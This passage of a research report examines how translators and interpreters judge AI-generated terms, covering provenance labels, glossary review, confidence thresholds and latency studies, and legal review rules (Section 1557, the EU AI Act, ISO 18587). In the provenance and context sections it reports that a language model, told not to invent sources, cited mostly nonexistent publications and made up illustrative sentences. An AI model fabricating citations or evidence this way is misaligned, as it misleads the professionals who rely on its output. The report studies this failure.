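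Briva-Iglesias has published the translations, so other researchers could check which errors in the raw machine output remained under each method. The comparison would be imperfect, because interactive proposals change as the translator types. A new trial with planted errors would give a cleaner comparison, although researchers would have to ensure that the system kept proposing the wrong word.

### Explaining where a suggestion comes from

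Another approach helps translators judge a suggestion by showing them how the software arrived at it. *Intellingo* (Coppers, Van den Bergh and colleagues, 2018) describes a translation tool built for this purpose. For each word or phrase, the tool lists possible translations and shows how often each one occurs in the machine translation, the translation memory and the termbase. When the translator points to one, the tool highlights it wherever it appears, along with the matching words in the source. It also shows in bold the parts of the machine draft that come from earlier human translations.

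In a first test with eight professionals, the tool showed which part of an old translation they could reuse. This helped some of them find uses for translations they would otherwise have ignored because of a low matching score. But one found the grammatical labels, such as "past participle", distracting. Coppers and colleagues concluded that translators welcome an explanation only if it helps with the translation and tells them something they do not already know.

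Another 26 professionals then compared versions of the tool with and without the explanations. The explanations reportedly helped translators assess suggestions better without harming their performance, but did not necessarily improve the user experience significantly. This comes closer to testing judgement than a comparison of speed alone would. However, translators could become better at assessing suggestions in general without catching more wrong ones, and the reported result does not include an over-reliance rate.

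A count can also mislead. A translation memory full of business letters might contain *considération* 40 times and *contrepartie* only twice, even though *contrepartie* is the right word for a contract. An explanation showing those counts would be accurate, but it might lead a translator who did not know the legal term to trust the wrong suggestion more.

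## Showing AI-generated terms so that a professional can judge them

The interpreters who advised on the design of SmarTerp wanted to see where each suggested term came from, so that they could decide whether to trust it. Researchers have proposed this and other ways to make AI-generated terms easier to judge, but have rarely tested them by showing professionals wrong terms and counting how many they accept. The clearest experiment is about latency and displayed only correct numbers.

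A term can go wrong at several points before anyone sees it. Software extracts terms from documents and finds equivalents for them, then either uses the equivalents in a machine translation or displays them when speech recognition detects the terms.

### From the documents to a glossary

Interpreter Assist, a tool from the remote interpreting company KUDO, takes noun phrases from a meeting's documents or from web pages on its topic. It scores them, largely by length and frequency, and offers the interpreter the top 100. In *KUDO Interpreter Assist* (Fantinuoli, Marchesini and colleagues, 2022), three professional interpreters classified 300 of these terms. On average, they considered 52.5% specialised, 46% general and 1.5% not to be terms. All three agreed on only 59% of the terms, so no single list would suit every interpreter.

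Language models can extract terms and their equivalents together, but they sometimes add terms that are not in the document. *Building from Scratch* (2025) tested several models on laws in Chinese, Japanese and English. The share of terms that the text did not support ranged from 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a standardisation law to 7.0% for GPT-4.1 on a trade union law. This rate excludes terms that a model missed, which a reviewer would find only by reading the law.

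Some translators run smaller models on their own computers, for example to keep a client's documents confidential. *Beyond the Cloud* (2025) found term extraction unsatisfactory with every such model it tested. One took 13 minutes to produce 39 German–Italian term pairs, some of them wrong, and added unwanted English equivalents. These models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better.

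The next step is to find equivalents. When KUDO's tool translated its English lists automatically, interpreters rejected 8.8% of the French equivalents and 10.6% of the Italian ones. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler, 2026) tested four language models on 160 English terms from earth sciences and natural language processing. The models received each term in a sentence and had to give its main French equivalent, plus any less common ones. A professional translator checked the answers against term databases and corpora (searchable collections of texts).

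Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best and GPT-4o worst, with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek in between. All four have since had successors. The models' mistakes included these:

| English term | Model's French | Problem | Correct French |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligner (a program) | *aligner* | A verb instead of a noun | *aligneur* |
| volatile cycling | *recyclage des éléments volatils* | Means recycling | *cycle des éléments volatils* |
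| megathrust earthquake | *séisme de mégaséquence* | Wrong concept | *séisme de méga-chevauchement* |
| mineral assemblage | *assemblage minéral* | Not the usual term | *assemblage minéralogique* |

Any French translator who saw the first term in its sentence would notice the mistake. The third is more dangerous because it sounds like a geological term, and only someone who knows the field or looks the term up would reject it. The fourth would probably not mislead a reader, though a geologist might find it odd.

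### From the glossary to the screen

A translator's software can insert glossary terms into the machine's draft. With a hard constraint, the system must use the required term. With a soft constraint, the system receives the term as a strong hint, for example in a language model's prompt, and can adapt or ignore it.

Hard constraints can force a glossary term into a sentence where the source word has a different meaning. Suppose the glossary requires *contrepartie* for "consideration", and a letter about the contract says "after careful consideration". A hard constraint would produce *après mûre contrepartie*, which is nonsense, instead of *après mûre réflexion*. A metric that checks only whether the required term appears would count this as a success.

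*Evaluating Terminology Translation Methods* (Salmenkivi-Friberg, Hauhio and Nieminen, 2026) found that soft constraints worked better than hard ones in translation from English into Finnish. It also found that common automatic measures of term accuracy disagreed with human judgements of whether the terms were correct. A high "term accuracy" score in a product brochure may therefore be a poor guide to how many terms a translator will have to correct.

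Recent systems still often fail to follow a glossary. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026) reports on a competition in translating scientific texts from English into Turkish, where models were much worse than human experts at following expert terminology. A small model trained for the task beat GPT-5.2 at correcting whole drafts with a glossary. The organisers of a terminology task at WMT (2026), an annual machine translation conference, also consider translation of scientific, technical and legal texts far from solved, although general translation between major languages is almost at human level.

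*Exposing the Cracks* (2025) found that language models' translations got worse when the material retrieved for them contained errors or irrelevant information. The paper reports a similar pattern on a terminology test in three language pairs. A wrong glossary entry can therefore end up in a fluent draft, where nothing distinguishes it from the words around it.

For interpreters, the last step is live lookup. Fantinuoli and colleagues tested this part of KUDO's tool in 2022 on nine general speeches and two specialised ones, each with a small and a large glossary:

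| | 200 terms | About 10,000 terms |
|---|---|---|
| General speeches: precision | 99.0% | 88.8% |
| General speeches: recall | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Specialised speeches: precision | 100% | 93.3% |
| Specialised speeches: recall | 96.3% | 96.3% |

With the larger glossary, the tool found no more of the expected terms and produced more false alarms. It had trouble with short everyday words such as "right" and "fee", and with verb forms such as "addressed" when the glossary listed "address". Giving the speech recognition software a list of expected names and terms raised recall on the general speeches from 77.5% to 82.5%. Without this kind of preparation, recognition can be much worse, as in the healthcare consultations that Tan and colleagues used.

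These precision figures seem to measure whether the speaker said the displayed term, not whether its translation was right. If one translation in ten is wrong and nobody corrects the glossary, the 99% precision on general speeches falls to about 89% (0.99 × 0.9), and the recall falls from 77.5% to about 70%. An accuracy figure for live lookup alone can therefore overstate the accuracy of the whole process.

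### Which designs have evidence

Seven features could help a professional deal with these errors:

| Feature | Evidence for interpreters |
|---|---|
| Provenance labels | Proposed |
| Approval before the assignment | In use, but its effect on errors is unmeasured |
| Source term beside its translation | Tried in SmarTerp without a comparison |
| Alternatives and context on request | Proposed |
| Confidence threshold | Proposed |
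| Low latency | Tested with students and correct numbers |
| Switching help off | Proposed |

For translators, the *Intellingo* trial provides slightly better evidence on provenance and alternatives, though no over-reliance rate.

### Provenance labels

A provenance label could be a coloured dot or an icon beside the term. Green might mean that *contrepartie* comes from the interpreter's own glossary, and orange that a language model has just generated it. The 15 interpreters and researchers in SmarTerp's focus group asked for this information, and so did interpreters who later tested the tool. Frittella therefore recommends making the origin of terms clear at a glance.

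The label has to come from the software's own record of where it found the term, because asking a language model for its source is unreliable. Minder and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to support each equivalent with a scientific publication and not to invent any. Most of the publications it cited did not exist, or existed only in English and not in the French version cited. The model also found fewer correct equivalents than before, though this may have been variation between runs.

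A translator can follow a genuine label back to the termbase entry and read its definition. An interpreter has no time for that, so the label is useful only if they have decided beforehand what to do about each colour. For example, they might say green terms as shown and replace orange ones they don't recognise with a more general word.

People may stop checking terms that carry a reassuring label. An approved term can still be wrong in context, like *contrepartie* for "consideration" in "after careful consideration", or someone may have approved it without checking it. To test whether labels help, researchers could plant errors among the green and orange terms, then compare professionals who see the labels with those who don't. If the labels led people to reject more wrong orange terms but accept more wrong green ones, the net effect would depend on how many errors each source contained.

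### Approval before the assignment

Interpreters may be able to judge a term the day before a meeting even if they can't in the booth. KUDO's tool lets them edit the automatically generated glossary, add terms to it and share it with colleagues. During the meeting, the tool shows only terms from that glossary or others the interpreter has selected. Fantinuoli and colleagues chose this approach because interpreters had said in a survey that they wanted full control over the terms and translations on the screen.

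They write that it allows interpreters to "trust blindly" what the tool suggests, which goes too far because the review is optional. If an interpreter skips it, roughly one term in ten could be wrong. Even a review may leave errors. If ten terms in a list of 100 are wrong and the interpreter catches half of them, the same share that the students in Geneva caught when post-editing, five wrong terms would remain. The interpreter would take these into the meeting and, having approved them, would have less reason to doubt them.

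At one minute per term, a proper review of 100 terms would take an hour and 40 minutes, which many interpreters may not have if the documents arrive the night before. The tool also doesn't help with terms missing from the glossary, which may be the ones the interpreter needs most.

Approving a term does not guarantee that the interpreter will use it. In *New approaches to studying the cognitive impact of a CAI tool*, Du and Muñoz Martín gave 22 Chinese trainees a glossary of about 100 terms half an hour before each of three speeches. The trainees could adjust the glossary, which contained all 33 terms the researchers counted. They had to look terms up themselves because the researchers had switched off InterpretBank's automatic display. Trainees using InterpretBank and those using Excel both started by rendering about 20% of the terms as in the glossary. In the last speech, the InterpretBank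 group reached 50% and the Excel group 38%.

Automatic display makes approved terms easier to use. In an experiment by Bianca Prandi that Du and Muñoz Martín describe elsewhere, participants rendered 96% of terms accurately with a simulated automatic display, 86% when they searched a CAI tool by hand, and 78% when they searched a PDF glossary. Neither experiment compared glossaries that interpreters had reviewed with unreviewed ones, so the effect of approval remains unknown.

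Du and Muñoz Martín also point out that interpreters who start from an automatically extracted list may not learn how the terms relate to each other, as they would by reading the documents first. That knowledge would let them notice a wrong term on the screen. A tool could preserve some of it by linking each term to the passage it came from, so that interpreters review terms in context.

### The source term, alternatives and context

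SmarTerp shows each term in both languages, with the translation highlighted. The focus group wanted this as a check on speech recognition. If the speaker says "pin" and the software transcribes it as "bin", an interpreter who sees "bin" beside the translation can tell what went wrong. With only the translation on the screen, they would have to work out the error from a word that makes no sense.

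Frittella saw no sign that the interpreters used the source terms. Some said they had no time to compare the two languages, and others found the extra text unnecessary. They may also have assumed the display was accurate because they knew they were in a test. Frittella suggests letting each interpreter choose whether to see one language or both.

Even an interpreter who reads both the source term and its translation will catch only some errors. The source term shows when the software has misrecognized a word, but not when it has mistranslated one. For example, *considération* looks convincing beside "consideration" even where it is the wrong translation. The source term would probably be more useful in dialogue interpreting, where the interpreter has a pause to read it and recognition errors may be frequent.

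Showing alternative terms could help translators correct errors. For "cross-entropy loss", a measure used in training AI models, one model in Minder and colleagues' test gave *entropie croisée* as the main equivalent and the correct *perte d'entropie croisée* as a less common one. A tool that showed only the first suggestion would have left out the correct term. A suggestion that is nearly right can also help a translator who knows how to search a corpus. The model's *systématique isotopique* for "isotope systematics" is not the usual term, but a corpus search for its two parts quickly leads to *systématique des isotopes*.

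Finding the right term from a list of alternatives takes experience, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, and they did not test whether translators found the right terms this way. A longer list also contains more wrong terms. A simultaneous interpreter would have to judge three alternatives in the time available for one, so a tool should show them only on request.

Context could appear on request too. Frittella proposes a pop-up that shows the transcript of the whole sentence when the interpreter points at a number, or a photo and short description when they point at a person's name. These might have prevented some of the mistakes about products and people's gender in the SmarTerp tests. But moving a mouse while interpreting adds another task, and nobody has tested whether interpreters could manage it. A colleague in the booth who isn't interpreting would find it easier.

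The context shown with a term must come from real text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to supply a sentence from a publication to illustrate each French term, it made up every sentence. An invented sentence is worse than none, because it makes a wrong term look as if specialists use it.

### Confidence thresholds and the precision rule

Software can also hide suggestions that are likely to be wrong. In The Linguist (2019), a magazine for language professionals, the computer scientist Graham Neubig proposed that a CAI tool should not show a suggestion when it may have transcribed the speaker incorrectly. Interpreters are already overloaded, so an unnecessary or mistaken suggestion could do more harm than good.

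Claudio Fantinuoli had proposed a similar rule in 2017. He argued that a CAI tool should have both high precision and high recall, but that developers who must choose should put precision first, because useless results may distract the interpreter. Frittella supports the rule on the grounds that interpreters want a tool they can depend on completely, and that some said they could not check its suggestions while interpreting. This is a reasonable argument and evidence of what interpreters want, but it does not show that they make fewer errors with a tool that puts precision first.

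A threshold also needs a confidence score that separates right terms from wrong ones. Minder and colleagues asked the four language models to rate their confidence in each equivalent. Average ratings were somewhat higher for correct answers, but the models often gave very high ratings to wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at lowering its ratings for wrong answers, but it also gave lower ratings to terms from natural language processing, the field in which it had its best result. A threshold based on these scores would hide many good terms and let through some bad ones. Developers could use other signals, such as the speech recognition software's own probabilities or whether the term appears in an approved termbase.

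An invented speech shows what the precision rule can cost. It contains 40 terms that the interpreter needs. With a low threshold, the tool shows 38 of them, 34 correctly. With a high threshold, it shows only 28, but 27 are correct. In the SmarTerp tests, interpreters made serious errors in 48% of renditions when the tool was wrong, and in the main study they left out the missing item 60% of the time. Applying these rates gives:

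| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right terms shown | 34 | 27 |
| Wrong terms shown | 4 | 1 |
| Terms not shown | 2 | 12 |
| Precision | 34 ÷ 38 = 89% | 27 ÷ 28 = 96% |
| Recall | 34 ÷ 40 = 85% | 27 ÷ 40 = 67.5% |
| Errors from wrong terms (48%) | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Omissions from missing terms (60%) | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | about 3 | about 8 |

The more precise tool prevents one or two wrong terms but leads to about six more omissions, so it produces more than twice as many failures.

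This does not refute Fantinuoli's rule, partly because the two rates come from only five tool errors and one missing number. Some interpreters might have left that number out even without a tool. Professionals may also know many of the terms that a cautious tool hides, and they may listen more closely if the tool regularly shows fewer terms. The two thresholds would produce the same number of failures if interpreters left out only about 14% of the missing terms.

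The total also counts a wrong term and an omitted one as equally bad. An interpreter who doesn't have a drug's name can say "the medicine", which is vague but true, and the doctor may ask which one. If the interpreter names a different drug, the mistake may go unnoticed. In this example, the high threshold is better if a wrong term does more than about four times as much harm as an omission. That is plausible for drug names but less so for a list of products at a trade fair, where leaving out six more names could be the greater failure.

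The best threshold may therefore differ between assignments. To set it, a developer would need to know how often interpreters repeat wrong terms, how often they drop missing ones with and without the tool, and how much each kind of failure matters to the client.

### Latency

A suggestion that arrives late leaves an interpreter less time to judge it. Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022), in *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, tested how long a delay interpreters can handle. Eight students interpreted a seven-minute English speech into Italian. A beep replaced each of its 25 numbers, so the students could get them only from the screen. The numbers appeared one second after the beep in the first section, and the delay grew by a second with each section, up to five seconds.

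The students' accuracy for numbers was 97% to 99% with delays of up to three seconds, 93% with four and 95% with five. Their accuracy for what the numbers referred to fell further, from 100% at three seconds to 86% at five. They also stumbled over 26% of the numbers at four seconds, compared with 6% at three. Fantinuoli and Montecchio conclude that interpreters can cope with a three-second delay without major disruption.

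The result is less certain than the percentages make it look. They appear to be based on 35 renditions, so the fall from 100% to 86% would be a difference of only five. Because the delay always increased during the speech, tiredness may explain some of the decline, while practice may have hidden some of the harm from the delay. The speaker was also slow, at about 105 words a minute.

The interpreters who complained about SmarTerp's latency of about two seconds may have been less tolerant because the speech they were interpreting had denser passages, with names and terms as well as numbers. They had also heard the items themselves, so they had to decide whether to start speaking or wait for the tool's suggestion.

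Because of the beep, the students could not compare the number on the screen with what the speaker had said, and the number shown was always correct. The experiment is therefore a good test of how interpreters cope with a delay, but not of how they judge what they are shown. A term is also harder to judge than a number, because the interpreter has to consider whether the equivalent fits the context, so three seconds might be acceptable for a number but too long for an unfamiliar term.

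Some delay can improve the suggestion. If a speaker says "in consideration of", the software may need the next few words to tell whether the phrase refers to a payment under a contract or means "in view of". Fantinuoli and Montecchio suggest using the time up to the three-second limit for models that take more context into account. Developers would have to check that the longer wait prevents more errors than it causes.

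### Screen layout and switching help off

Interpreters do not always prefer the layout that is safest for them. In a 2021 survey of 525 interpreters, reported by Frittella, 82% wanted items to stay on the screen as long as possible, and 59% wanted new items to appear below older ones. Separate columns for terms and numbers were preferred by 40%, and a single shared column by 39%. To make new items stand out, 38% chose bold type, 28% a different colour and 23% a larger font.

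Keeping items visible helps an interpreter who is a few seconds behind, but it can also cause errors, such as the confusion of diamonds with nickel in the SmarTerp test. Frittella recommends removing the highlight from items that are no longer relevant. The items could still stay on the screen, which would satisfy the majority in the survey. No one has tested whether this prevents such errors, and the software would have to recognise when an item is no longer relevant.

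Frittella also recommends that interpreters be able to switch off the whole tool or parts of it. An interpreter who knows the subject well could turn off terms and keep numbers and names. This would reduce clutter on the screen and remove some opportunities for commission errors. At the patent hearing, some interpreters did much the same by looking only at the column they found useful.

An off switch also has drawbacks. Frittella notes that most users never change a program's settings, so the default matters more than the option to change it. Switching a feature off in the middle of a speech takes attention, and an interpreter who forgets having done so may wait for a term that will never appear. It would be safer to choose the settings before the assignment and have the screen show clearly which kinds of help are off.

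Translators have more freedom than interpreters to switch help on and off as they work. Software could hide the AI's suggestion for a specialised term until the translator has chosen an equivalent. To save time, it could do this only for terms missing from the approved termbase.

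## Rules that require a human reviewer, and what they assume

Several rules require a person to check machine translation, but none of the main ones sets a minimum time for the check or a share of errors it must catch. The US health-care rule specifies little beyond who the reviewer must be. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, but it covers very little translation and the relevant part does not apply yet. ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing, describes the work in the most detail but is voluntary.

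### The US health-care rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. According to Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, it applies to virtually the whole health system and protects the more than 25 million people in the United States who speak little English.

The regulation on language access, 45 CFR 92.201 (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*), allows hospitals to use machine translation but requires a "qualified human translator" to review it when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A consent form would need review, but a notice about visiting hours probably would not.

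A qualified translator must be proficient in both written languages and any specialised vocabulary, translate accurately and impartially, and follow professional ethics. A hospital therefore cannot give the draft to an employee just because they speak some Spanish. But the regulation does not require post-editing experience, set a minimum time for the review, or state that the reviewer must compare the draft with the source.

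The regulation also does not specify what happens to the reviewer's corrections. Earlier wording from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), quoted in Slator's *US Endorses Post-Edited Machine Translation*, required a qualified translator to have "reviewed the translation for accuracy and edited it as needed". The current text requires only that the translator review it. The difference may matter little in practice, because the regulation separately requires language services to be accurate, and a hospital that ignored a correction would probably break that requirement.

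The same regulation sets no conditions for a translator's review, but it does set them for video interpreting. The picture must not lag or blur, it must be large enough to show the interpreter's face, and staff must be trained to use the equipment.

It is less clear how the rule applies to speech. HHS describes machine translation as text-based, according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, while Youdelman and de Kervor include speech-based translation. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that the framework neither clearly covers nor excludes AI. When a patient needs interpreting, though, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter. Reviewing spoken machine translation would make little sense anyway, because the patient hears it at once and an interpreter listening for mistakes could interpret the conversation instead.

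In a December 2024 guidance letter, HHS also told health providers to translate important documents and provide interpreters free of charge, according to the American Hospital Association. HHS restated the duty to have critical machine translations reviewed but set no time for the review.

The requirement was still in force in July 2026. HHS (2026) announced in June that a federal court had struck down parts of the 2024 rule that contains it, but only where they expanded the definition of sex discrimination. HHS also plans to propose further changes, which the Center for Reproductive Rights expects to concern sex discrimination too (*Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*, 2026).

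### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This support could include enough time, but the Act does not mention time.

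Article 14 covers almost no ordinary translation. Whether software of this kind counts as high-risk depends mainly on a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples, and the list also includes asylum and the courts, but not translation. A translator who post-edits a commercial contract is therefore not overseeing a high-risk system, and neither is an interpreter who uses a CAI tool at a conference.

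Asylum cases are harder to classify. A system that helps officials examine asylum claims is on the list, but the Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work, unless they profile people. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work. The exemption less clearly covers a system that interprets the asylum interview, because the applicant's answers can decide the case and a mistranslated date could make a truthful account look inconsistent.

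Even where Article 14 covers a system, nobody has to comply with it yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, reports that the regulation postponed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027.

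In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, a lesson about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Awareness of automation bias might therefore help a translator reject a wrong term without helping them notice an error the software has left unmarked. In the same experiment, an order to verify had no significant effect, which is discouraging for rules that only order a review.

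### The standard for post-editing

Translation agencies, freelancers and in-house departments can be certified under ISO 18587. The current edition, from ISO (2017), covers "full" post-editing, which aims to produce a text comparable to a human translation. "Light" post-editing aims only for a comprehensible text, and the standard describes it in a non-binding annex.

The standard sets requirements for post-editors' competences, qualifications and professionalism. It also treats post-editing as work with the source, the machine's draft and the final version, which implies more clearly than the US rule does that the post-editor should have the source. Post-editors are there to "edit and correct" the draft, so they have the authority to replace a wrong term.

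Someone other than the reviewer may decide whether to use machine translation. The standard requires the provider to have a process for judging whether a text is suitable for it, in consultation with the client where appropriate. A freelancer who works directly for a client counts as the provider and takes part in this decision, but one who works for an agency may simply receive the draft.

The standard does not set a minimum time either. Its introduction presents machine translation as a solution for projects with "a very tight time frame and/or with a reduced budget". Translators say they cannot check properly under these conditions.

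ISO 18587 is being revised. In *ISO 18587*, an article for a British association of translation companies, Crossley expected the revision to appear in October 2026. But DIN (2026), the German standards body, was still inviting comments on the draft until 11 November, so the 2017 edition remains current. The draft's new title refers to "non-human translation", a term meant to include language models. Crossley had reported that the group could not change the title without withdrawing and replacing the standard.

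According to DIN, the draft covers qualifications for project managers as well as post-editors, continuing professional development, a fuller analysis of whether a text is suitable, and a revision step. ISO defines revision as comparing the translation with the source. A second person may catch errors that the first missed, but probably fewer than if their misses were independent. If each person independently missed 40% of errors, 16% would remain. But both read the same fluent sentence, and the errors that the first person misses tend to be the hard ones. In Skitka's simulator, a second crew member made no significant difference.

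The draft also has an annex on quality estimation. An agency might use quality estimation scores to decide which sentences a post-editor reads closely. That would save time, but the post-editor would be more likely to miss errors in sentences with good scores.

Professional bodies also publish guidance. The International Federation of Translators, an umbrella organisation for national associations, issued a position paper on AI in interpreting in 2024 and one on translators' wellbeing in 2025. Such papers can influence contracts and procurement, but they do not bind hospitals, courts or agencies.

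### What a reviewer needs

The three main rules cover different parts of what a reviewer needs to judge a machine's draft:

| | Section 1557 | AI Act | ISO 18587 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Critical, technical or accuracy-dependent health texts | High-risk systems, so very little translation | Providers that choose to follow it |
| Competence | Required | Required | Required |
| Minimum time | None | None | None |
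| Access to the source | Not stated | Not stated | Part of the process |
| Power to reject output | Not stated | Required | Power to correct the draft |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | From December 2027 | Yes, under revision |

All three rules require competence, which does help. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, researchers who post-edited texts in their own field left about half as many errors untouched as the other group. The other group included translators, which shows that a general language qualification has limits. A qualified medical translator should do better on a discharge sheet than a qualified legal translator, and Section 1557 partly accounts for this by requiring the necessary specialised vocabulary.

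But competent reviewers also miss many errors. In the trials of error highlights, professionals working without them missed between 38% and 56% of the serious errors that researchers had planted. These translators had the source, could change anything and knew they were in a study. They would have met every condition in the table except a minimum time.

It is also unclear how much more time would help, because none of these trials gave some translators twice as long as others and compared the errors they missed. A minimum time would at least prevent a hospital from buying a review too short to do properly. At 1,000 words an hour, for example, a 500-word consent form takes half an hour, so a reviewer who returns it after five minutes has probably not compared it with the source.

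### The case for requiring a reviewer

A reviewer who catches only half of the serious errors still keeps many from reaching patients. If 100 translated leaflets each contained one such error, reviewers working without highlights would correct about 62, at the rate van Tellingen and colleagues found. Few other safeguards would do as much, and the hospital can add highlights or a second check later.

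Requiring a reviewer also makes it harder for a hospital to save money by using no translator at all. Without the rule, patients might get an unreviewed translation or none. *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a US Commission on Civil Rights report that lists reliance on relatives, children and untrained bilingual staff among hospitals' current problems. A cheap machine draft with an imperfect review could be considerably better than asking a patient's young child to translate.

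Such rules also establish who is responsible. If a hospital publishes a machine translation of a critical text without review, a patient can point to a specific duty the hospital broke, without having to prove that the software was defective. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that HHS can investigate and that patients can sue in some circumstances. They also mention a study that identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases involving failures to provide language services.

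Redress has weakened under Title VI, an older civil rights law that also protects these patients. HHS removed liability for unintentional discrimination from its Title VI regulations on 24 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Private individuals had been unable to sue on that basis since 2001, so the main loss is the possibility of HHS enforcement. This matters for translation because a hospital that issues a badly translated leaflet rarely intends to discriminate. The change does not affect the review requirement in Section 1557.

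Requiring a human reviewer can place responsibility on the wrong person. If an agency allows ten minutes to review a document that needs an hour, the reviewer's name is on the result, even though the agency's decision caused the errors. A fairer rule would make the organisation responsible for the conditions of the review as well as for arranging it.

### When a review replaces a better check

Critics object that a required review can make a text seem approved when nobody has properly checked it. A nurse may be suspicious of a raw machine translation but hand out a reviewed one without hesitation. Certification could have a similar effect on clients. Crossley describes ISO 18587 as a way for companies to show clients that they follow a regulated approach, but certifying a process does not show how many errors remain in a particular text.

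Whether this does more harm than good depends on what other checks the review replaces. Suppose again that 100 leaflets each contain one serious error. In some hospitals, a nurse goes through each leaflet with the patient and an interpreter, which catches 70% of the errors. The number that get through would be:

| | No check with the patient | Nurse and interpreter check with the patient |
|---|---|---|
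| No review by a translator | 100 | 30 |
| Translator catches 62% | 38 | 11 |

If nothing else changes, the review helps in both kinds of hospital. Where nobody was checking with patients, even a mediocre review is a large improvement. The review does harm only if the nurse stops going through the leaflet because a translator has approved it, which would raise the number from 30 to 38.

These figures are invented, and none of the translation experiments tested whether people check less after a review. The objection is plausible by analogy, because students in Skitka's simulator who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors. The Commission's report also lists over-reliance on machine translation or AI "without clear quality controls" among hospitals' problems, but this does not show that review requirements cause it.

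A hospital could test how well its reviews work, without waiting for a change in the law, by having a second translator check a random sample of its leaflets for errors the first reviewer missed. OKA could do the same with its Wikipedia articles.
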